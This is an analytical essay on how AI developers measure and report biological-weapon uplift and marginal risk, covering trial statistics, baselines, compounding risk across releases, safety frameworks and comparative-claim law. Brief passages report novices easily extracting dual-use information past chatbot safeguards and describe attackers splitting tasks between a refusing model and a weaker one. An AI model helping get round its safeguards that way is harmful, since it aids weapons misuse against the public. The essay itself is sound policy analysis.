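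On these scores, no model could have reached the upper limits. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4 and a gain of 75 points. The better people do with the internet alone, the less uplift a model can show, even if everyone who uses it ends up with a working plan. Ratios from such small groups are also unstable. If the control group had averaged 20%, the same result for Opus 4 would have given a ratio of about 3.2, which is above the acceptable level.

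Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon or the research firm Nemesys Insights, ran the largest of these trials. They tested an unreleased model on plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and found what they call material uplift only for radiological ones. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

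A gain counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to improve a plan they already had. A model that helped a lot with writing plans but not with improving them would be reported as providing no material uplift. This standard helps avoid false alarms, but OpenAI's point about missed dangers applies here too.

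### How no gain and a fourfold gain can both be right

Two studies of novices, published in February 2026, used models from around mid-2025 but got different results. Hong and colleagues asked for finished laboratory work and found no significant benefit from AI, while Zhang and colleagues asked for correct answers and found that AI made people about four times as accurate. The obvious explanation is the difference in tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly concludes that AI may help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical work.

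"Four times as accurate" is also a ratio, and it can describe people who still get most answers wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterorrism* gives the scores on one of the eight tests that Zhang and colleagues used, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. Novices with AI scored 28%, which beat the 22% average of leading experts working without AI but still meant failing nearly three quarters of the test. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human involvement, so the novices were getting much less out of AI than it could give.

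The difficulty of laboratory work doesn't alone explain why AI didn't help there. Suppose success requires both a correct plan and good hands-on skills, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that AI raises the share of people with a correct plan from 20% to 80%, and that half of all people have the skills. Overall success then rises fourfold, from 10% to 40%. If only one person in a hundred had the skills, success would still rise fourfold, from 0.2% to 0.8%. A harder physical step lowers the success rates with and without AI, but it doesn't change the ratio between them.

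Something else must explain the laboratory result. People with only the internet may have worked out the right plan anyway, given eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. The models may also have given bad advice. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the laboratory study, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

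*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, supports the idea that bad advice played a part. It examines one task in which people had to choose materials on a computer before starting the physical work. In the original study, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen correctly and 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the physical stage could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

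According to Rodriguez and colleagues, AI models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. That is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has tested it in a laboratory. The counts above describe only the AI group, so they help explain why so few people succeeded, but not why the AI group did no better than the internet group. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for protection. They too write for SecureBio, whose staff co-wrote the study by Zhang and colleagues, so these three sources are not fully independent.

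### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

In the laboratory trial, four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been the higher one. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting people's chances to roughly a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Starting from 6.6%, that means a success rate with AI of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

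The statistical power of a trial is the chance that it will give a significant result if there really is an effect of a given size. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (a + b)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 is the success rate without AI and p2 is the rate with it. At the 5% significance level, a is 1.645 if the researchers test only for an improvement and 1.96 if they test for a change in either direction. For a power of 80%, a common target, b is 0.842.

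Suppose AI really doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Then:

- p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) = 0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762
- (p2 − p1)² = 0.066² = 0.00436
- 0.1762 / 0.00436 ≈ 40.5
- n ≈ 40.5 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 250, or 40.5 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ≈ 318

So the researchers would need about 250 to 320 people in each group, and they had 76 and 77. The same calculation for other effects gives:

| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
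|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | 860 to 1,090 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 250 to 320 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 80 to 100 |

The trial was therefore nearly large enough to detect a tripling of the success rate, but much too small to detect a doubling reliably. Hong and colleagues similarly estimate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, which is slightly less than doubling the rate, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

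Before the trial, the researchers expected about 19% of people to succeed with the internet and 40% with AI, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. The work turned out to be much harder than they and the experts they consulted had thought. If successes were even rarer, a trial would need more people. For example, if only 1% of people could finish a task with the internet alone, detecting a doubling would take about 1,800 to 2,300 people in each group, and few organisations could run an eight-week laboratory course for about 4,000 novices.

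Researchers can learn more from a small trial by looking at partial progress. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, the team estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. It suggests that AI gave a modest benefit, but is also consistent with no benefit.

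In the same analysis, an effect much larger than 2.6 times looks unlikely for novices using models from mid-2025, so anyone who feared that these models would make novices ten times as likely to succeed can worry less. A developer could fairly say that the trial found no clear benefit and that its results make a very large one unlikely. The developer couldn't fairly say that the trial showed AI gave no uplift.

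An AI developer that wants to show that its model adds no danger also has an incentive to run a small trial, which costs less and is more likely to find "no significant difference". A drug company that wants to show that its drug works has a reason to run a large one, because a small trial may miss the benefit. Medicine avoids the developer's problem when a company wants to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. The company has to say in advance how much worse would be acceptable, then show that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. If developers had to do the same for uplift, the laboratory trial would pass with a limit of 3 times and fail with a limit of 2.

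### What even a perfect trial would leave out

If a trial showed conclusively that a model made no difference to people's chances of success, the marginal risk per attempt would be zero, but the absolute risk could still be high. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 1 in 100 when people had only search engines, it would still be 1 in 100 with the model. Zero may well be the right number for a developer deciding whether to release the model, but a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines needs to know the absolute risk. OpenAI's finding that step-by-step methods were easy to find online makes GPT-4 look less important, but it is also a reason for concern about the absolute risk.

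A trial also can't show how many people will try. Over a year:

expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds

Uplift trials measure how much a chatbot improves people's chances of success, but not whether it leads more people to try. Researchers recruit participants, give them a task and usually pay them, so everyone makes an attempt, with or without the chatbot. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to carry out an attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year. If a chatbot persuades another 20 people to try, with the same chance of success, the expected number rises to 0.03 a year, even though the uplift per person is zero.

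The evidence on whether AI could have that effect is mixed and too weak to quantify it. In the laboratory trial, people with AI were more likely to start tasks. Over the eight weeks, people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI grew less convinced that it did. A would-be attacker might therefore start because of what he imagines AI can do, then give up after using it. He would also leave a record of his questions with the company that runs the chatbot, which might help the police find him. The number of people who want to kill at random also seems to be small. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism".

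Results also go out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared six months later. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that even the most advanced models of that time could do, since people could combine those models with other software. The trial also covered only novices working alone, so it doesn't measure what trained biologists or organised groups could do with the same models. OpenAI's experts seemed to gain more than its students.

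Marcus wrote in 2024 that a reassuring result for GPT-4 would reveal nothing about GPT-5. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had stopped saying that its best models lacked dangerous biological capabilities.

### How developers changed their argument in 2025

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, distinguishes two ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can show that the model isn't capable of anything dangerous, or that it is safe even if it is capable. Until the spring of 2025, developers relied on the argument from lack of capability. Within about three months, four of them switched for their most powerful models:

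| Developer | Models | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | May and August |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | July and August |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August |
| xAI | Grok 4 | August, a month after its release |

They all said that their models might help someone make a biological weapon, not that they definitely could. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold but could no longer rule it out. Its uplift trial gave a ratio of 2.53, which was within the company's acceptable range but, in its view, too close to the limit. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, and released Sonnet 4 without them because that model's results were clearly lower.

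Anthropic interpreted its trial cautiously. The result was below the company's limit, but Anthropic acted as though the true figure might be above it. OpenAI had described a difference that wasn't statistically significant as mild at most. With 8 to 10 people in a group, Anthropic's reading is much easier to justify.

The developers' argument may have changed more sharply than their models did. The post's author had already complained that the developers' test reports for earlier models didn't support their claims that those models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. If that complaint was right, some earlier models may have had these capabilities before anyone said they might.

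An uplift trial on the model without safeguards shows how much there is to protect against, but when a developer relies on safeguards, readers also need to know how often they fail. The main safeguards are filters that detect and block dangerous answers, and security that stops criminals from stealing the model and running it without filters. According to the post, OpenAI and especially Anthropic published decent evidence for their filters, Google DeepMind published almost none, and xAI's claims were doubtful. It is more critical of the companies' security, saying that they either didn't claim to be safe from groups of hackers or made claims that were hard to believe.

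Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information out of the models despite the safeguards. This shows how little the older safeguards did to stop a determined novice. It isn't a fair test of the new protections, because most of the models in the study predate them and only 11% of participants used Opus 4.

When a developer says that its product gives no more dangerous help than a web search, it may now mean the product with its filters working. That claim may be true even if the underlying model is very dangerous, so it holds only while the filters work. Anyone who found the gap in Anthropic's filters during the eleven months it was open could have had more help than such a claim suggested.

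AI developers still use the argument from 2023. In April 2026 biosecurity experts told the *New York Times* that several chatbots had given them detailed advice about turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". A search engine is much less likely to do that, because the user has to know what to look for. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm, but that risks remained and they were strengthening their safeguards. The experts' account, like the early warnings, lacks a control group. The companies' reply is also weak, because the fact that the information is public doesn't show that the answers would give a novice no extra help. If the companies were sure the answers gave no extra help, they would have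 little reason to block them.

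## Comparison with AI models already released, and how small increases add up

A developer can also compare a new model with the AI models people already have. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives the same dangerous help, one more model like it may add little risk. Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. But each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no developer has to report.

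### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two baselines that are easy to confuse. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they meant.

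The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured increase. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon with a search engine, 4 in 1,000 with the best existing model, and 5 in 1,000 with a new one. The new model makes success five times as likely as with a search engine, but only 1.25 times as likely as with the best existing model. If a developer counts AI models as existing tools, it can truthfully report "a small increase over existing tools", but readers who take "tools" to mean search engines will badly underestimate the increase.

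The post-AI baseline suits a developer that wants to know what withholding its model would change, while the pre-AI baseline suits anyone who wants to know how much AI has changed the overall danger, such as a government planning its defences. The pre-AI baseline is becoming harder to measure, since researchers who run web-search trials already have to keep AI-written answers away from their control groups. But it doesn't change over time, so results from different years can be compared.

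### How ten small increases become a large one

Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 0.1%. Developers then release ten models, one after another, and each raises the risk by 20% over the level just before it. After n releases:

risk = 0.1% × 1.2ⁿ

| Release | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous level | Points added by this release | Points added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
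| 1st | 0.12% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5th | 0.25% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 7th | 0.36% | 20% | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 10th | 0.62% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.52 |

Every developer can truthfully report an increase of 20%, yet the total risk has risen sixfold. The tenth release alone adds slightly more than the entire original risk. If the risk then stayed at 0.62% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a decade would be about 6%, compared with 1% at the original level.

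A rule that no release may raise the risk by more than 25% would allow all ten releases, but a fixed limit of 0.3% a year would stop the seventh.

Developers can also make each increase look smaller by releasing more often. The same sixfold rise is an increase of 519% if it comes in one release, 20% in each of ten, and less than 10% in each of twenty. This can happen unintentionally, since developers have ordinary commercial reasons to update often. Simultaneous releases cause a similar problem. If five companies measure their models against the same baseline in the same month, and each model adds risk equal to 20% of that baseline, the total risk doubles although no company reports an increase of more than 20%.

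The example assumes that every release adds risk, but some may not. A model that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, and better filters or vaccines could lower the total. Still, people who work on these policies take the possibility of a gradual build-up seriously. Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up, and report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use and that they prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

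### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI relied partly on a post-AI baseline when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and its developer can't filter requests on someone else's computer. OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training that model to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with web browsing, and at hacking challenges.

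The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capability compared with other open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier.

If OpenAI judged o3 correctly, the comparison with o3 gives some idea of how dangerous gpt-oss is, because it ties the result to a fixed threshold. The comparison with other open models shows only relative danger, and would have come out the same if gpt-oss and all the others had been far more dangerous.

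Open-weight releases also change the baseline permanently. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Whatever gpt-oss added, however little, is now part of what the next developer can compare its model with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, their joint document from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, warns that small increases across successive releases can compound. It calls for developers to check periodically whether the threshold for release should change.

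Tse and colleagues also suggest lighter precautions for open models well below the level of the best closed ones. This suggestion needs some care, because working filters stop a closed model from giving an attacker all the help it could. A much less capable open model can therefore be the most useful one an attacker can get. They partly allow for this by recommending lower danger thresholds for open models, because users can strip out the safeguards.

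### Rivals' models in the safety frameworks

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models when deciding how much risk to accept:

| Company and version | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival that has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards |
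| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI could lower its safeguards, on several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models of similar capability with weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Everything else that could lead to the same catastrophe | A model is "critical" only if the catastrophe would not happen without it |
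| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Microsoft weighs the extra capability alongside other factors, such as its test results and safeguards |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | A model crosses the threshold if it gives "material" uplift beyond these |

These clauses show what the companies allowed themselves to do, not that any of them had lowered its safeguards. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework from July 2025.

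OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Staying more protective than the rival can still leave OpenAI's safeguards weak. If a rival's filters miss half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI's could miss 49% and still meet this condition. The main limit on OpenAI is therefore the condition about overall risk, and its effectiveness depends on how well the company can estimate that risk.

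The clause is from the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company was applying the framework's Critical cybersecurity threshold to Astra (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the option of adjusting security levels. It still argued that some protections have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

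Under Meta's definition, an attack can depend on AI models without any of them being "critical". Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and either one would be enough for a terrorist group to carry out an attack. If one model were missing, the group could use the other, so neither is essential and neither would be "critical", although the attack would not happen if both were missing.

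Amazon's wording illustrates the confusion that Alaga and Chen describe. "Existing tools" might mean only tools such as search engines, or it might include other companies' AI models. If it includes them, a model that gives attackers as much help as it did last year could drop below the threshold because a rival has released one that helps them just as much.

### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

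Anthropic has changed its approach the most. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised in the original policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

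Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives the reasons. The total risk from AI depends on several developers. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to take regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following alone. The company added that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

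Version 2.2 of Anthropic's earlier policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's description of that policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same" is therefore not quite right. That exception has become part of the reasoning behind the new policy.

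The new policy does more than the old one to stop a relative claim from hiding the level of risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone's models combined. If it decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also publish:

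- what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- any benefits of continuing
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

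These requirements are useful, and other developers could copy them. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is "high" and whether the argument plays a "major" role. It also defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic acting alone, but governments or an agreement between developers could reduce them.

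The policy uses both kinds of baseline. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. For its marginal risk analysis, it uses the models that competitors have now. Competitors' models therefore don't affect whether a model crosses the threshold, but they might affect whether Anthropic goes ahead with it.

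Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, it promises to delay further development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does. It makes no such promise for a close race with a careless rival, where the temptation to lower standards is greatest. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover.

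Even matching the best competitor may not be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' published commitments, found that a company that copied every leading practice from its peers would score 54%, triple the median.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says that its new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop", in a list that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since voluntarily postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay shows that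 a developer with close rivals can still wait a little, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do so again.

### "Others already offer this, so we add little"

All these clauses rest on roughly the same argument, which one can call the replaceability argument. For deliberate misuse, it goes like this:

1. A rival's model gives attackers the same help as ours and has weaker safeguards.
2. Attackers know about the rival's model.
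3. They can easily switch to it.
4. They gain nothing by using both models together.
5. So if we lower our safeguards, the total risk stays about the same.

Companies will often struggle to establish even the baseline for comparison, because they need to know what a rival's model can do and how good its safeguards are. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider can't necessarily see them in the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a company under commercial pressure may be biased towards overrating its own protections and underrating its rival's.

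Attackers may not know which model is the most helpful. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI and 5 in 1,000 with a model's help. Four of them know about a careless rival's model and use it. The other six try only the most famous chatbot, which refuses. If the developer of the famous chatbot reasons that the help is available anyway and removes its safeguards, all ten get help:

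- before: 4 × 5/1,000 + 6 × 1/1,000 = 0.026 expected attacks a year
- after: 10 × 5/1,000 = 0.050 expected attacks a year

The expected number nearly doubles, even though the famous chatbot offers only what was already available. The same thing happens if all ten know about the rival's model but six can't get it to run. Running an open-weight model may require expensive hardware and some technical skill, whereas anyone can use a chatbot on a website.

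The assumption that attackers gain nothing from a second model is probably the weakest. Williams and colleagues cite research by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) on attackers who combine models. An attacker can give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the openly malicious parts to a weaker model that doesn't. Two models with weak safeguards and different strengths could also help an attacker more than either one alone.

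The argument is more convincing for theft. If a thief can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, they gain very little by stealing another, and extra security prevents almost no harm. Google DeepMind's clause covers roughly this case. The argument still requires the models to be equally capable at the tasks that matter, not just to have similar average test scores.

For harms that nobody intends, the number of people exposed matters more than what attackers could get elsewhere:

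| Type of risk | Does "others already offer this" keep the total the same? |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model | Yes, if an equally capable model is free to download |
| Deliberate misuse | Only if attackers know of the other model, can easily switch and gain nothing by combining the two |
| Accidents, such as harmful medical advice | No, unless the users would otherwise have used an equally unsafe model |
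| Loss of control over a model | Probably not, because each model is another chance of failure |
| Wider effects on society | Probably not, if these grow with the number of models in use |

Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million. If a second company with 50 million users relaxes its safeguards to the same level, about 50 more people get such advice, even though the second chatbot is no more dangerous per user than the first. The total would stay the same only if those 50 million people had switched from the first chatbot.

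Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control disaster, a second such model could double the risk. If the two chances are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If both models would fail for the same reason, because their developers use the same flawed methods, the combined risk could stay close to 1%. It could also exceed 2% if escaped models made each other more dangerous.

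### Who is responsible when several developers create one risk

Some critics object even if all the conditions hold and a developer adds very little risk. They argue that there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each must be responsible for a sizeable share of the total. If the chance of human extinction is unacceptable, a third or even a tenth of that chance is surely unacceptable too.

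But a developer's marginal contribution to the risk can be much smaller than its equal share. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, it prevents the others from doing so.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds it | Chance that everyone dies | Added by the last developer |
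|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer raises the risk from 86.4% to 89.28%, an increase of 2.88 percentage points. Any of the three can truthfully say that the risk would fall by only 2.88 points if it alone stopped. These three reductions add up to 8.64 points, so more than 80 points of the risk are not attributed to any developer. If all three stopped, the risk would fall to zero.

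When the risks are small, the risk the last developer adds is nearly equal to its share of the total. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the last one would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third. Judging a developer only by the risk it adds therefore excuses it most when the total risk is highest, which is a strange property for a safety standard.

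The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Both clearly acted wrongly, even though neither made a difference to whether he died. Parfit thought we shouldn't consider only the effects of each act separately. In his view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

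His second case resembles the ten releases. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer can say that he made no victim noticeably worse off, but by the end all the victims are in agony.

Courts sometimes reason in a similar way. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every mine liable for failing to protect him.

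The best reply is that a developer controls only its own actions, and should choose the ones that lead to the best outcome. Suppose the third developer in the example does such good safety research that the chance of the first powerful AI killing everyone falls from 90% to 85%, whoever builds it. The total risk with three developers is then 99.2% × 85%, or 84.3%, compared with 86.4% with only two. If the third developer withdrew to avoid taking part in a collective wrong, everyone would be in slightly more danger. Anthropic makes this kind of argument for staying at the frontier.

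Parfit's view doesn't settle whether that developer should withdraw, because the developer may also belong to a set of people who are reducing the risk. But the reply depends on the developer's own estimate of the benefit, and all three developers could make the same claim. It also assumes that the other two don't react. If a third competitor makes everyone hurry and the 85% goes back up to 90%, its participation has made things worse.

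If the numbers are right, the reply may justify a developer's decision to continue, but it doesn't justify describing the danger as small. A developer that stays in the race because leaving would raise the risk to 86.4% should be willing to say that the risk is still 84.3% if it stays.

### Older standards for railways and medical devices

Regulators in other industries also use relative standards. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "at least as good overall"). Williams and colleagues quote a description of it as requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than "the existing state of the art". Because the comparison is of overall risk, engineers can accept a little more of one risk if they reduce another.

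GAMAB's baseline is the state of the art, which a railway has to match, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses take effect when a rival is less careful. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Railways also have long accident records, so people know roughly how dangerous the existing system is and have accepted that danger. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by frontier AI.

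The principle works best when the new system replaces the old one. If a new train is as safe as the train it replaces and carries the same passengers, the total risk doesn't rise. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar comparison when an organisation replaces an existing process with an AI system, since the organisation often can't measure the true error rate of either. But new AI models are usually used alongside existing ones, at least for a while, and open-weight models remain available permanently, so ten equally safe models can together create more risk than one.

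American law applies a relative standard to many kinds of medical device, and the comparisons can form a chain. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a new device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. That earlier device may have been cleared the same way, so the FDA can clear a device at the end of a long chain without requiring a new clinical trial.

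The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, went through this procedure before its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, 2013) traced the hip's chain of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than five decades. One product's failure doesn't show that the whole procedure is unsafe, and the procedure lets useful devices reach patients sooner. But the case shows how far removed a device can be from the evidence that its clearance ultimately rests on.

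Small differences can build up along such a chain, as they did in the ten releases. If each new device could be 5% riskier than the last without anyone detecting it, the twentieth could be about 2.65 times as risky as the original (1.05²⁰). Comparing each device with the original as well as the previous one would reveal the drift. The same drift could occur under the EU's concept of a "similarly safe or safer" AI model.

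The FDA distinguishes clearance by equivalence from approval, which normally requires the manufacturer of a high-risk device to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Under FDA rules, a company misbrands its device if it suggests that going through the 510(k) clearance procedure means the device has official approval. No equivalent rule stops an AI developer from presenting "no more dangerous than models already available" as though someone had found those models safe.

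## What law and advertising rules require of comparative safety claims

A true statement can break the law if it misleads people. In the United States, this principle comes mostly from investor and consumer protection rules, and California and New York have since written it into laws on catastrophic AI risk. Most of these rules protect a particular audience, so a comparison that is lawful in one document can be unlawful in another.

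### Half-truths and silence

A company has no general duty to reveal everything it knows, but once it speaks about a subject, it must include any facts needed to keep the statement from misleading people.

*Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.*, a 2024 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a company whose subsidiary stored fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. One fuel the subsidiary stored typically contained about 3%. The company didn't discuss the new limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that fuel had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

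Investors sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans false statements to investors about important facts. The rule also bans leaving out important facts if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. The Court unanimously held that the rule covers half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information", but not pure omissions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

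A developer that calls a model its "safest yet" has made a claim about safety, and the rule against half-truths applies if the claim misleads by leaving out important facts. If the document had not mentioned safety, this rule would not apply, however dangerous the model was. The law is stricter for a registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public. A company can be liable for saying nothing about facts that it has a duty to include in that statement.

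The Supreme Court declined to give guidance on when a half-truth is misleading, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split*. An earlier case about opinions is a better guide to what a developer would have to add to its claim.

### "We believe this is our safest model yet"

Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. Investors sued after the government accused the company of taking illegal payments from drug makers. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that an opinion can imply facts about how the company formed that opinion. For example, if a company writes that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will probably assume that it has asked a lawyer.

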